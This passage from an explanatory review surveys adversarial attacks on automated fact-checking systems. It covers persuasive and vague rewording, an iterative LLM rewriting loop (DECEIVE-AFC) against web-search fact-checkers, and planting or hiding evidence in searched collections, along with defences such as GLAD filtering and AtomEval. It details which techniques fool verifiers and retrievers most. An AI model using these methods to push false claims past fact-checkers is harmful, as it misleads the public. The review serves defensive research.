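All eight commercial models in the study did worse on the harder claims for every kind of evidence. Some gaps, such as GPT-5.4's two points on tables, could be due to chance because each figure comes from only about 200 claims. The two sets also contain different claims, so the gaps don't measure the effect of rewording a claim.

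Part of the advantage of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes from accepting fewer claims, including true ones. On charts, they accepted only 55.9% and 52.6% of true claims, compared with 75.6% for Gemini 3.0 Flash. Instructing Gemini to accept only fully supported claims made it behave more like Claude, rejecting more true and false claims.

Giving the models a list of the relevant facts did not consistently help. Explaining how the facts were related helped more, and stating the overall conclusion brought accuracy close to 100% on the clinical trials and tables. As with the Canada Cup claim, the difficult step was combining facts the models already had.

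### Fifteen ways to make a claim persuasive

The claims described so far require more reasoning because they contain more facts. Leite and colleagues kept the central fact and changed the rhetoric around it. They used a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, to rewrite each claim with 23 persuasion techniques from propaganda research. They selected the 15 techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of a sample.

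The three verifiers, RoBERTa (2019), Mistral-7B (2023) and Llama-3-8B (2024), were trained to answer true or false. The claims came from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a later dataset whose evidence includes Wikipedia tables and lists. FEVEROUS claims are about three times as long as FEVER claims and have about 4 pieces of gold evidence each, compared with 1.6 in FEVER.

Two simulated attackers use the rewritten claims. The random attacker picks a technique without knowing how it will affect the verifier. The worst-case attacker tries all 15 versions of a claim and keeps the one that moves the verifier's output furthest towards the wrong answer. The table gives accuracy with gold evidence and, in the "claim only" rows, without any evidence. "Best ordinary edit" is the most damaging of six simpler edits.

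| Verifier and test | Original | Best ordinary edit | Random technique | Worst of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| Llama, FEVER | 90.3% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Mistral, FEVER | 91.4% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |
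| RoBERTa, FEVER, claim only | 81.4% | 75.5% | 68.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama, FEVER, claim only | 82.8% | 73.3% | 62.3% | 1.0% |
| Mistral, FEVER, claim only | 84.4% | 75.9% | 68.4% | 3.8% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS, claim only | 64.1% | 62.9% | 57.5% | 1.0% |
| Llama, FEVEROUS, claim only | 61.7% | 56.9% | 51.8% | 4.4% |
| Mistral, FEVEROUS, claim only | 64.5% | 60.7% | 55.0% | 1.0% |

Even a randomly chosen persuasion technique did more harm than any ordinary edit. On FEVER with gold evidence, persuasion lowered RoBERTa's score by 17.9 points, compared with 9.8 for replacing words with synonyms, 7.4 for typos, 4.2 for informal style, 3.1 for paraphrasing, 2.1 for translation into German and back, and 1.4 for swapping words. The paper describes the effect of persuasion as more than twice that of earlier attacks, but on FEVER with gold evidence it was 1.6 to 1.9 times that of the most damaging edit.

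The same language model wrote both the paraphrased and the persuasive claims. Paraphrasing did little harm, so most of the extra loss came from the persuasive content rather than from rewriting by a model. Length does not explain the extra loss either, since persuasion added fewer than 1.5 tokens per claim on average.

Two further checks suggest the result does not depend on one setup. When Llama-3-8B wrote the persuasive claims instead of Qwen, RoBERTa's accuracy on FEVEROUS with gold evidence barely changed, from 72.6% to 72.7%. The accuracy of a Llama verifier trained on neither dataset also fell on FEVER with a random technique, from 89.3% to 77.1%, so the vulnerability is not just a result of training on plain FEVER sentences. However, all these verifiers are small by 2026 standards, and Leite and colleagues did not test any of the leading commercial models.

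### Why evidence stops evasion but not sabotage

Gold evidence changed the direction of the errors. The table shows RoBERTa's rates of evasion (accepting a false claim) and sabotage (rejecting a true one).

| Error and attacker | FEVER, claim only | FEVER, gold evidence | FEVEROUS, claim only | FEVEROUS, gold evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, random | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| Sabotage, random | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
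| Evasion, worst case | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| Sabotage, worst case | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

When the technique was chosen at random, giving the verifier evidence reduced evasion by more than three quarters but made sabotage more common. Leite and colleagues suggest that persuasive wording breaks the match between claim and evidence, which biases the verifier towards "false".

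This bias would arise if the verifier looks for support for the whole claim. Persuasive wording adds material that an encyclopaedia will not support. For example, the evidence may confirm that a song reached number one, but not that everyone is celebrating it. A verifier with only two labels cannot answer Not Enough Info, so it is likely to label the claim false because of the unsupported part, even when the underlying claim is true. When the underlying claim is false, that label is correct, and the verifier can still find the contradiction despite the rhetoric. If a claim puts a football club in the wrong county, for instance, the evidence still includes the sentence that names the right one.

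Some of these rejections may be defensible, because under the strict standard in *When Verification Fails*, a verifier should reject a claim if any part lacks support, including the part about everyone celebrating. Leite and colleagues instead judge a claim by its central fact, and they told the Llama and Mistral verifiers to focus on it. RoBERTa takes no such instructions and was trained only on ordinary FEVER or FEVEROUS claims. A test with Not Enough Info as a third option would show how many of the sabotaged verdicts were due to unsupported rhetoric rather than a misjudged central fact.

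### Why vagueness works best

Some persuasion techniques made false claims pass as true far more often than others. The table gives each technique's evasion rate against RoBERTa with gold evidence.

| Technique | What it adds or changes | FEVER | FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Vague or unclear wording | 38% | 15% |
| Repetition | Repeated words or phrases | 25% | 10% |
| Appeal to values | Tradition, religion or ethics | 11% | 4% |
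| Flag waving | Group pride or patriotism | 10% | 6% |
| Slogan | A short, catchy phrase | 7% | 18% |
| Appeal to authority | An authority's endorsement | 7% | 4% |
| Appeal to popularity | Other people's agreement | 5% | 6% |
| Loaded language | Emotional words | 4% | 3% |
| Guilt by association | A link to someone disliked | 4% | 2% |
| Name calling | An insulting label | 2% | 3% |
| Whataboutism | Wrongdoing elsewhere | 2% | 2% |
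| Appeal to hypocrisy | An accusation of hypocrisy | 2% | 1% |
| Casting doubt | Questions about competence or motives | 1% | 3% |
| Red herring | An unrelated topic | 1% | 1% |
| Conversation killer | A phrase that ends discussion | 1% | 1% |

Obfuscation was most effective on FEVER because it weakens the contradiction between claim and evidence. A verifier can easily reject "50 days" when the evidence gives 30. In one rewritten claim, "50 days" became "approximately one and a half months", which is still wrong but leaves no number of days to compare. Cautious wording had a similar effect on the newer models in the October 2026 study of ordinary rewriting.

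Repetition kept the false detail but added more text that matched the evidence. One false claim gave the number of Hunger Games films as three instead of four, and its rewritten version repeated the title three times. A model that accepts the rewritten version makes the same kind of error as one that accepts a compound claim because its most prominent part is true.

Insults and changes of subject rarely worked once the verifier had evidence. Red herrings added about ten tokens to a claim, more than any other technique, but had an evasion rate of only 1%. Obfuscation hardly changed the average claim length.

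The evasion rate for obfuscation was much lower on FEVEROUS than on FEVER. Leite and colleagues attribute the difference to richer, more structured evidence. FEVEROUS claims are also longer, so making one detail vague may leave other details that the evidence contradicts. The study's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

These rates cover evasion only. Sabotage caused most of the wrong verdicts in the random attack, and the paper does not break it down by technique, so it is unknown which technique lowered overall accuracy most.

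### Vague claims are harder to search for

A vague claim can also keep the retriever from finding the evidence that would refute it. Leite and colleagues tested two retrievers on Wikipedia pages. BM25 ranks pages by the words they share with the claim, while Contriever compares numerical representations of what the claim and the pages mean. They measured recall at 5, the share of the gold evidence that appears in the first five results.

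With a random technique, BM25's recall at 5 fell by 17.4 points on FEVER and 15.9 on FEVEROUS. Typos, the most damaging ordinary edit for BM25, cost 10.6 and 2.4 points. Contriever lost less to persuasion, 8.0 and 12.1 points. The averages hide large differences between techniques:

| Technique | BM25, FEVER | BM25, FEVEROUS | Contriever, FEVER | Contriever, FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | −52.8 | −55.5 | −42.0 | −45.1 |
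| Slogan | −29.4 | −28.8 | −22.6 | −31.9 |
| Appeal to values | −27.1 | −31.4 | −11.6 | −22.5 |
| Repetition | −8.7 | −2.9 | −2.1 | −2.4 |
| Appeal to authority | −7.5 | −7.2 | +0.6 | −4.8 |

Obfuscation often removes the names and details that a search depends on. One rewritten claim about the Malaysian plover, a bird, refers to it only as "the species". A verifier with gold evidence can still identify the bird, but a retriever given only the claim has almost nothing to search for. Repetition, which fairly often led the verifier to a wrong verdict, barely affected the search because it kept the original words.

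With the worst-case attacker, recall at 5 was at most 9% for either retriever on either dataset. Leite and colleagues call this a complete failure of the fact-checking system, but they tested retrieval and verification separately and did not measure how often the full system would accept a false claim. If the search found nothing useful, a system with three labels might answer Not Enough Info rather than endorse the false claim.

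### What the worst-case figure means

RoBERTa's 16.4% accuracy on FEVER means that, for more than 80% of claims, at least one of 15 persuasive versions fooled it. The success rate of a typical version can be much lower, because an attacker needs only one of the 15 to work. If each version succeeded 5% of the time, independently of the others, the attacker would still succeed on 54% of claims, since 1 − 0.95¹⁵ = 0.54.

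Leite and colleagues do not make this calculation for their own results, but the evasion table supplies the numbers. If the techniques failed or succeeded independently, the share of false claims that at least one technique could make pass would be:

Expected evasion = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)

Here p₁ to p₁₅ are the evasion rates of the 15 techniques.

| Dataset | Average technique, as reported | Expected from 15 independent attempts | Observed worst case |
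|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 7.0% | about 74% | 75.9% |
| FEVEROUS | 3.9% | about 57% | 43.4% |

On FEVER, the worst-case result is almost exactly what 15 independent attempts would produce. On FEVEROUS it is lower, which could mean that several techniques tend to succeed on the same claims.

The calculation is rough because the rates in the evasion table average 8.0% on FEVER and 5.3% on FEVEROUS, slightly above the overall rates the paper reports for the random attacker. Scaling them down to match lowers the predictions to about 69% and 46%. The gap on FEVEROUS then almost disappears, so that gap is weak evidence that the failures overlap. With or without this scaling, repeated attempts can explain most of the jump from single-digit evasion to the worst-case figures.

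Worst-case sabotage is close to 100% for the same reason. With an average success rate of 39% per attempt, an attacker would almost never fail 15 times in a row.

The relevant figure depends on what the attacker can see. Someone who rewrites a claim once and posts it is closer to the random attacker. The worst-case attacker needs to query the verifier repeatedly and see its confidence score for each answer. The results also depend on the number of versions tried, so a worst-case figure from 15 attempts can't be compared with one from 5 or 100.

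Newer models might resist such an attacker better, but *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested them only on ordinary rewriting, not on rewording designed to fool them.

### Is a vague claim still false?

Vague wording, like hedging, can change a claim's correct verdict as well as the verifier's answer. For example, replacing "50 days" with a sufficiently vague phrase may turn a claim that was either right or wrong into one that is neither.

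Leite and colleagues checked for this by hand. An annotator judged 30 rewritten claims for each of the 23 techniques, using the gold evidence and without seeing the original claim, and could answer Not Enough Info. The researchers then dropped the eight techniques that kept the original verdict in at most 80% of cases, including appeals to fear, which kept it in only 7%.

Among the 450 sampled claims from the remaining techniques, 90.2% kept their verdict, 8.2% became unverifiable and 1.6% had their verdict reversed. Obfuscation preserved the verdict more often than average, in 28 of 30 claims, and the other two became unverifiable. If that rate holds in general, unclear labels cannot explain most of obfuscation's 38% evasion rate on FEVER.

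The check is less reassuring for individual techniques. The 30 obfuscated claims were split across two datasets and both labels, so only seven or eight were false FEVER claims, the group behind the 38% figure. The annotators also judged only the central fact of each claim, and they had to decide what that fact was. In one obfuscated claim, the ending of the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* has "a nuanced disconnect from the holiday season". The film ends with a Thanksgiving dinner, but readers could reasonably disagree about whether that contradicts the claim.

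Invalid claims also distort the worst-case figure much more than the random one. If about one version in ten is invalid, a random attacker will use one about 10% of the time. The worst-case attacker chooses from 15 versions of each claim, and about 79% of claims would have at least one invalid version, based on each technique's preservation rate and again assuming independence. The attacker may often select an invalid version, because the verifier is likely to misclassify an unclear claim.

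Errors in the original labels can have the same effect. One of the paper's examples of successful evasion is the claim that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record. FEVER labels this claim false, but the gold evidence describes the album as her fourth studio album and third major-label record. When patriotic language was added to the claim, the verifier changed its answer from "false" to "true". The study counts this change as a failure even though the new answer agrees with the evidence.

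## What goes wrong when the system must find its own evidence?

A complete fact-checking system uses the claim first as a search query and then as the statement to judge. Rewording the claim can therefore make the search miss the evidence, which is why vague wording harmed search so much in the persuasion tests of Leite and colleagues. The verifier cannot use a passage that the search did not return, so at best it will answer Not Enough Info, which is wrong if the evidence exists.

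### Matching words or matching meaning

The simplest retrievers match words. For example, the search that Pavlíček and colleagues built in 2026 lowercases the claim, removes common words, and looks for passages that contain any of the remaining words. Embedding-based retrievers, such as Contriever in the persuasion tests, instead compare embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning.

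Word matching and embeddings can lead to different evidence for the same claim. *How Robust are Fact Checking Systems on Colloquial Claims?* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that word-matching systems retrieve the page about the animal for a conversational claim that the actor Nikolaj Coster-Waldau hosts a show and "was with Fox at one point". An embedding also reflects the words around "Fox", such as "host" and "show", so it should be closer to the page about the broadcasting company.

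Many systems now use both methods and merge the two rankings. Pavlíček and colleagues do this with reciprocal-rank fusion:

Score of a passage = sum over the two rankings of 1 / (60 + its rank)

Ranks start at zero, and a passage missing from a ranking scores nothing from it. If a rewording removes the gold passage from the word-matching list but leaves it at the top of the embedding list, it scores 1/60, or 0.017. An unhelpful passage in tenth place on both lists scores 1/69 + 1/69, or 0.029, and ranks above it. The gold passage can still be among the 40 candidates that a second model then reorders, so merging gives some protection if only one of the two searches fails.

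### Chatty claims

People rarely talk the way an encyclopaedia is written, so Kim and colleagues turned FEVER claims into casual remarks to test how much this matters. For example, a claim that *Kung Fu Panda* was released in theatres in 2006 became "Have you watched Kung Fu Panda? It came out in 2006." A language model wrote several hundred versions of each claim, and filters removed those that lost the names or changed the meaning, leaving only about 6%.

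The table shows results on the original claims and then on the casual ones. The verifier is CorefBERT, a 2020 model. Document recall measures how well the retriever finds the right Wikipedia pages.

| Source of evidence | Document recall | Label accuracy | FEVER score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold evidence | – | 77.5% → 67.7% | – |
| Word matching | 90.0% → 72.2% | 73.8% → 60.9% | 69.5% → 52.4% |
| Embeddings | 84.0% → 79.6% | 61.1% → 61.0% | 52.4% → 55.4% |

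The word-matching retriever did better on the original claims but lost 17.8 points of recall on the casual ones, four times as much as the embedding-based retriever. Filler words were a major cause. The pages that the word-matching retriever returned most often included those for "It", "I", "You" and the band Yes. None of the embedding-based retriever's ten most frequently returned pages came from a filler word.

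Kim and colleagues call document retrieval the weakest part of the system. The 17-point drop in its FEVER score supports this, because that score gives credit only when the system returns the right evidence. But label accuracy fell by 9.8 points with gold evidence and by 12.9 with evidence found by word matching, so most of the loss in accuracy would have occurred even with perfect search.

The embedding-based system is almost unaffected in the table, but that result depends on the verifier. When the same retriever was paired with an ordinary BERT verifier, label accuracy fell from 62.9% to 51.2%. The comparison between retrievers is also somewhat uneven. Kim and colleagues trained their systems separately on each style of claim, so the embedding-based retriever could learn to ignore "yeah" and "you know", while the word-matching tool could not.

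The remaining losses are more telling because the verifiers had already trained on casual claims. But part of the loss may come from faulty labels. When people judged a sample of the rewritten claims against the gold evidence, they agreed with the intended label 82% of the time, compared with 96% for the originals. Annotators later checked the Supported and Refuted claims in the test set, but not those labelled Not Enough Info.

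### Missing names and misleading names

FEVER systems depend heavily on names, because most claims name the Wikipedia page that settles them. For their 2019 competition entry, Kim and Allan wrote some claims that don't name the page. One was that no university has more than five alumni who became US president. The Harvard University page lists eight, which refutes the claim, but the claim doesn't mention Harvard.

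Kim and Allan also replaced names with less familiar ones. For example, one true claim is that Kanha Tiger Reserve, in India, has a significant population of swamp deer. The sentence that lists the reserve's animals uses the name "barasingha", and a separate sentence explains that the two names mean the same animal. A search for "Kanha" can find the right page, but the system still has to select both sentences and connect them. Kim and Allan expected systems to answer Not Enough Info in such cases.

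These examples illustrate the problem but give little indication of how often it occurs, because the entry contained only 19 claims of these two types and the competition reported no separate failure rate for them. During development, Kim and Allan tried a similar claim, that more than ten people have walked on the moon. Three of seven systems labelled it correctly, but none returned the evidence they had chosen.

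Names in a claim can also mislead the search for evidence, especially when the claim is false. To refute a claim, the system has to find a page that states the truth, but its query contains the falsehood. *Robust Information Retrieval for False Claims with Distracting Entities* (Dong, Christodoulopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a claim that the actor Johnny Galecki "only acted in NBC shows". Four of the top five sentences that the paper's BERT retriever selected were about NBC programmes, including one presented by Johnny Carson, who shares Galecki's first name.

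Dong and colleagues found that such mismatched names are more common in false claims. Among FEVER claims with at least two recognised names, 77% of Refuted claims had names with no direct link in the Wikidata database, compared with 58% of Supported ones. Their retriever found no gold evidence for 330 of 3,333 Refuted claims and 205 of 3,333 Supported ones. Evidence was therefore harder to find for false claims, even though nobody had reworded them to defeat the search.

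To isolate the effect, Dong and colleagues swapped a name in each of 1,102 true claims for another of the same kind. The evidence to be found stayed the same, but recall was only 68.8%, compared with 91.9% on ordinary claims. In a sample of 100 swapped claims, 73 were clearly false, 5 were still true, and the rest were hard to judge, often because they made little sense. These flaws matter less for testing search than for testing verdicts, because the retriever should find the same sentence either way.

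Adding similar swapped claims to the training data raised recall on this test to 81.3%. Using separate retrievers for supporting and refuting evidence raised it to 76.7%. The first method had an advantage because its extra training claims came from the same procedure as the test claims. On ordinary claims, the separate retrievers did slightly better.

### Would searching again help?

A system can search more than once. Pavlíček and colleagues use the invented claim that the founder of Acme was born in France, which takes three passages to verify. The first identifies Mira as Acme's founder, the second gives her birthplace as Alder, and the third places Alder in France. The third passage shares only the word "France" with the claim, so a single search may miss it. After retrieving the first two, a system can search for Alder's location.

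The extra searches helped little. Pavlíček and colleagues let their 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 system continue searching in several ways, including with a plan of questions to answer and with an agent that chose its own searches. None of these methods recovered the accuracy that the system lost when it moved from small, easy collections to the full source collections. The agent also brought no clear gain on 714 further Wikipedia claims. However, these claims were not reworded, and a larger model might write better follow-up queries.

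### Attacking systems that search the web

*DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) tests rewording on fact-checkers that combine a language model with live web search. It targets three systems:

- HiSS (2023), which splits a claim into smaller ones and answers questions about each
- LEMMA (2024), which writes several search queries and adds the results to the model's reasoning
- DEFAME (2024), which chooses its tools and how far to search as it goes

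The attack runs in a loop of up to ten rounds. In each round, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rewords a claim, and a stand-in fact-checker, a version of GPT-4o with web search, judges the new wording. Other components then assess the result and check that the meaning hasn't changed. If the attempt fails, the process repeats. The attacker needs no access to the three target systems, which receive only the finished claims.

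The test used 1,642 real-world claims from the MOCHEG dataset, split almost evenly between two labels, so guessing would score about 50%. For comparison, the study applied four of FactEval's spelling edits.

| System | Original claims | Letter swaps | Phonetic spelling | Look-alikes | Leetspeak | DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiSS | 77.5% | 70.1% | 73.4% | 69.1% | – | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 59.1% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 55.2% | 51.1% |
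| DEFAME | 78.7% | 73.1% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 70.6% | 53.7% |

DEFAME lost 25 points to DECEIVE-AFC, which left it barely better than guessing, but at most 8.1 points to spelling edits. The gap was smaller for LEMMA, which lost 15 points to DECEIVE-AFC and 10.9 to leetspeak. HiSS has no leetspeak result because it refused to judge many of the garbled claims.

DECEIVE-AFC did better partly because its loop could try ten times per claim against its stand-in, while the spelling edits had one attempt and no feedback. But rewordings chosen to fool the stand-in also fooled three other systems, so the weakness is not specific to it.

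### Three points of failure

The study groups its rewordings by the part of the system they target. Some make a claim's key terms less prominent, so the system writes poor queries and retrieves irrelevant or unreliable pages. The language model may then reason correctly from the wrong pages.

Other attacks target the system's reasoning. The system may find the right pages, but complicated wording makes it harder to connect them to the fact being checked.

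The remaining rewordings turn a simple claim into one that takes several steps to check, as in the multi-hop claims of FEVER 2.0. Each step can fail, so a system that completes each one 90% of the time will complete three in a row only 73% of the time.

DECEIVE-AFC did not measure how often the searches found the right evidence, so it is unclear how much of DEFAME's 25-point loss came from bad search rather than bad reasoning. The study reports that successful attacks usually changed how the system justified its verdict, but a change in the retrieved pages could also cause that.

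The stand-in's results suggest another explanation. It judged 90.5% of the original claims correctly but only 57.4% after the attack. The study notes that the stand-in could often find a published fact-check containing the original claim and its verdict. Rewording a claim could therefore lower accuracy just by making that fact-check harder to find. Human fact-checkers face a similar problem because they increasingly use embeddings to match new claims to earlier fact-checks, while people online keep editing the claims (Magomere, La Malfa and colleagues, *When Claims Evolve*, 2025).

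### What the meaning check changes

The study ran the loop without the meaning check to see what that check contributed, but kept the final check on whether a reworded claim was valid.

| Version | Verdicts changed | Valid successes |
|---|---|---|
| With meaning check | 42.1% | 36.6% |
| Without it | 43.3% | 23.1% |

The attack changed slightly more verdicts without the check, but only about 53% of those changes counted as valid, compared with 87% with the check. Counting every changed verdict as a success would have made the two versions look almost equally effective, even though nearly half of the changes made without the check had altered the claim too much.

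Inside the loop, the original and reworded claims had to imply each other, but the final check only required them to be similar in meaning and not contradict each other, with people reviewing the borderline cases. Two claims can meet that standard and still need different verdicts. For example, "she won a medal" doesn't contradict "she won a gold medal", but evidence of a silver medal supports the first and refutes the second. The reported accuracy after the attack therefore depends partly on how careful the human reviewers were.

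### When the evidence is false

So far, the evidence has been correct but hard to find. An attacker who can change the sources can make the system find false evidence instead.

In *Synthetic Disinformation Attacks on Automated Fact Verification Systems*, Du, Bosselut and Manning (2022) used Grover, a 2019 language model, to write ten fake articles for each FEVER claim and added them to the collection the systems search. They used only claims whose correct label was Refuted or Not Enough Info. The accuracy of a system using CorefBERT fell from 73.1% to 28.6%, mainly because it began labelling claims Supported. Accuracy still fell to 34.8% when the attack could place only one false sentence in the evidence. MLA, a stronger system from 2021, fell less, from 75.9% to 51.9%.

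The volume of text mattered less than how closely it matched the claim. When Du and colleagues added 74 million documents based on real online news instead of the fake articles, CorefBERT's accuracy fell by less than 3 points. The fake articles had an unrealistic advantage, though, because Grover received the exact claim as a title and copied it outright for about 20% of claims. Du and colleagues also assumed that the retriever would find a fake article if its title contained the right name.

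*Fact-Saboteurs* (Abdelnabi and Fritz, 2022) distinguishes between hiding true evidence and planting false evidence. Like rewording a claim, hiding breaks the match between the query and the evidence, but it does so by changing the evidence. The strongest hiding attack cut a system's accuracy on true FEVER claims from 89.0% to 25.9%, and 90% of the changed verdicts became Not Enough Info. The hiding attacks worked only if the attacker could replace the original text. When the original sentence stayed in the collection beside the altered one, accuracy barely changed.

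Even with the true evidence still in place, planting one false sentence per claim lowered accuracy on false claims from 71.2% to about 44%, and planting two lowered it to 38.4%. An attacker who cannot edit a trusted page may therefore only need to publish a new page that the system will search.

It was harder to make the system label true claims Refuted. In a small test with 150 true claims, it often kept its Supported verdict even when false sentences outnumbered true ones. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that this happened because the model looks for any sentence that agrees with the claim, not because it is robust. That would also explain why one false sentence was often enough to get a false claim labeled Supported.

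### Why resistance to rewording is not enough

A verifier that resists rewording gives the same verdict on every version of a claim as long as the evidence stays the same, so false evidence will lead it to the same wrong verdict on all of them.

Abdelnabi and Fritz tested this by paraphrasing the claims after planting the false evidence. They kept only paraphrases that had not changed the system's verdict before the attack, so the system was already robust to these rewordings. The planted sentences still misled it. Its accuracy on the false claims was 40.5% with the original wording and 39.1% with the paraphrases.

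Verifiers that rely on their evidence do better on the symmetric test of Schuster and colleagues, but training them to do this could make them more vulnerable to planted evidence, because a verifier that always follows its evidence has no defence against a convincing fake. The system has to protect itself by deciding which sources to trust, for instance by requiring independent sources to agree, as Abdelnabi and Fritz recommend.

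### Filtering out fabricated evidence

Another defence is to remove suspicious passages before the verifier reads them. Qazi, McCrae and Nasir (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, propose a filter of this kind, called GLAD. It assumes that genuine evidence about a claim tends to agree in topic and vocabulary, and it gives each of 20 retrieved sentences two scores:

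Meaning score = 1 − average similarity between the sentence's embedding and those of the other 19

Word score = 0.6 × distance from the main group + 0.4 × (1 − size of the sentence's own group / 20)

The filter computes the word score by sorting the sentences into three groups by vocabulary and treating the largest group as genuine. It then rescales both scores to a range of 0 to 1, averages them, and keeps the 10 least suspicious sentences.

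Qazi and colleagues tested GLAD on two datasets of real-world claims, RAWFC with three labels and LIAR-RAW with six. They had the language model Gemma 3 write five false sentences for every training claim. These sentences made up 3.1% of the RAWFC training evidence and 7.4% of the LIAR-RAW training evidence. The verifier was DeBERTa, a 2021 model. The table gives its average F1 over five runs with each of two embedding-based retrievers.

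| Dataset and retriever | Clean | Contaminated | With GLAD | False sentences removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 0.556 | 0.519 | 0.570 | 85% |
| RAWFC, Qwen2 | 0.574 | 0.533 | 0.563 | 86% |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 0.271 | 0.140 | 0.236 | 72% |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen2 | 0.266 | 0.133 | 0.239 | 70% |

On LIAR-RAW, contamination halved an already low F1, and GLAD recovered 73% to 80% of the loss. The RAWFC results are less certain, because the losses were about as large as the variation between runs. Leaving GLAD on when there was no contamination had little effect, changing F1 by at most 0.012.

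The removal rates look less impressive because GLAD always discards 10 of the 20 retrieved sentences, and discarding 10 at random would remove about 50% of the false ones. The meaning score alone removed 57% to 78%. The word score alone removed only 17% to 27%, so it mostly discarded genuine evidence, yet adding it to the meaning score improved the results.

The experiment also tested a different threat from the one in the two earlier studies. Qazi and colleagues put false sentences only into the training evidence, and the verifier searched clean evidence during testing. The damage therefore came from what the verifier had learned, and the results do not show whether GLAD would protect against a fake article that a system finds while checking a new claim.

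GLAD may do worse in that situation if there are many fakes, because it treats the largest group of sentences as genuine. An attacker who floods the results with fakes that agree with one another could make the true evidence look suspicious. Qazi and colleagues did not test the filter against an attacker who knows how it works, and they call such a test the most pressing next step.

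## How much of the measured drop is a real failure?

If a rewrite turns a false claim into a true one, a verifier that switches from Refuted to Supported has classified the new claim correctly. The attack success rate normally counts this switch as a successful attack.

*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two language models rewrote a false claim that the film *Reign Over Me* dates from 2010. The evidence describes it as a 2007 film. Both rewrites changed the verifier's verdict. GPT-4.1 kept the false year, writing that insider reports put the film in 2010. Mistral-7B gave the year as 2007 and added a rumour about 2005. The evidence supports the 2007 date and does not mention the rumour, so Refuted would be a poor verdict on that rewrite.

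### Checking a claim piece by piece

AtomEval is a method for removing such cases from the count. It works in three steps:

1. A language model splits the original claim into atoms. Each atom has a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as dates, quantities, "not" or "only". For the film, these might be "Reign Over Me", "is", "an American film" and "made in 2010".
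2. A second model tests whether each atom follows from the rewrite. Separate rules check that dates, quantities and words such as "only" still match.
3. A changed verdict counts as a success only if every atom passes.

The check runs in one direction. A rewrite may add new material, as long as a reader can still recover the original statement from it. Cen and colleagues call the resulting measure the validity-aware attack success rate (VASR):

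VASR = (changed verdicts where the rewrite keeps every atom) / (originally correct verdicts)

The ordinary attack success rate (ASR) has the same denominator, so the gap between the two rates is the share of claims whose verdict changed after the rewrite lost part of the original statement.

### What was left after the check

Cen and colleagues applied this to 400 Refuted claims from FEVER and left the evidence unchanged. GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B each rewrote every claim in five ways, with one attempt per rewrite and no feedback from the verifiers, for a total of 4,000 rewrites. The verifiers were BERT (2018) and Gemma-7B (2024), both trained on FEVER's Supported and Refuted claims. Before any rewriting, BERT judged 331 of the 400 claims correctly and Gemma judged 375 correctly.

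The table lists the ASR first, then the VASR. "Complex" rewrites add facts or date reasoning, as in Hidey and colleagues' FEVER 2.0 attacks, and "omission" rewrites remove or weaken details.

| Type of rewrite | Rewriter | Gemma-7B | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual wording | GPT-4.1 | 17.1% → 2.4% | 12.7% → 10.3% |
| Casual wording | Mistral-7B | 40.5% → 4.8% | 25.7% → 9.7% |
| Complex | GPT-4.1 | 8.0% → 7.5% | 57.1% → 51.7% |
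| Complex | Mistral-7B | 68.3% → 8.8% | 90.0% → 15.1% |
| Mixed facts | GPT-4.1 | 16.5% → 8.3% | 31.1% → 13.3% |
| Mixed facts | Mistral-7B | 37.1% → 4.3% | 58.6% → 14.2% |
| Omission | GPT-4.1 | 41.1% → 2.1% | 25.1% → 1.5% |
| Omission | Mistral-7B | 78.4% → 0.3% | 49.9% → 0.0% |
| Unsupported detail added | GPT-4.1 | 2.9% → 2.9% | 11.2% → 11.2% |
| Unsupported detail added | Mistral-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 39.0% → 12.7% |

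Mistral's omission rewrites seemed to be the best attack on Gemma, with an ASR of 78.40%, but their VASR was only 0.27% because just one of the 294 rewrites that changed a verdict passed the check. Most of the 294 had removed the detail that made the claim false.

GPT-4.1's complex rewrites were a real threat to BERT, keeping 51.66 points of their 57.10% attack success rate (ASR). Mistral's complex rewrites had a much higher ASR, 90.03%, but kept only 15.11 points.

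The check also changes how the two verifiers compare. Across all ten rows, the rewrites changed 35% of Gemma's correct verdicts and 40% of BERT's, so the two look about equally weak. If we count only the rewrites that passed the check, the rates fall to 5% for Gemma and 14% for BERT. Gemma 7B seemed easier to fool than BERT in the earlier BODEGA results, but those used a similarity score instead of a check like this one.

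### Putting the false statement back

If a verdict changed because the meaning changed, restoring the meaning should restore the verdict. Cen and colleagues took 40 rewrites that had changed a verdict but failed the check, 20 for each verifier. They had GPT-4.1 restore the original false statement with as few edits as possible.

All 40 repaired rewrites passed the check, but only 9 still fooled the verifier (7 for BERT and 2 for Gemma). For the other 31, the verifier went back to Refuted, which suggests that most of these "successes" had depended on the change in meaning. But the repairs also brought the wording closer to the original claim, which may have contributed to the reversals. With only 40 cases, the true share of repaired rewrites that still fool the verifier could be anywhere from about 12% to 38%.

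### Why similarity and fluency filters miss the difference

Many studies try to exclude bad rewrites with automatic scores. Cen and colleagues tested two such filters. One kept rewrites whose embeddings were close to those of the original claims. The other kept rewrites with fairly low perplexity, meaning that GPT-2, an older language model, assigned their words fairly high probability.

| Rewrites and verifier | ASR | After similarity filter | After fluency filter | VASR |
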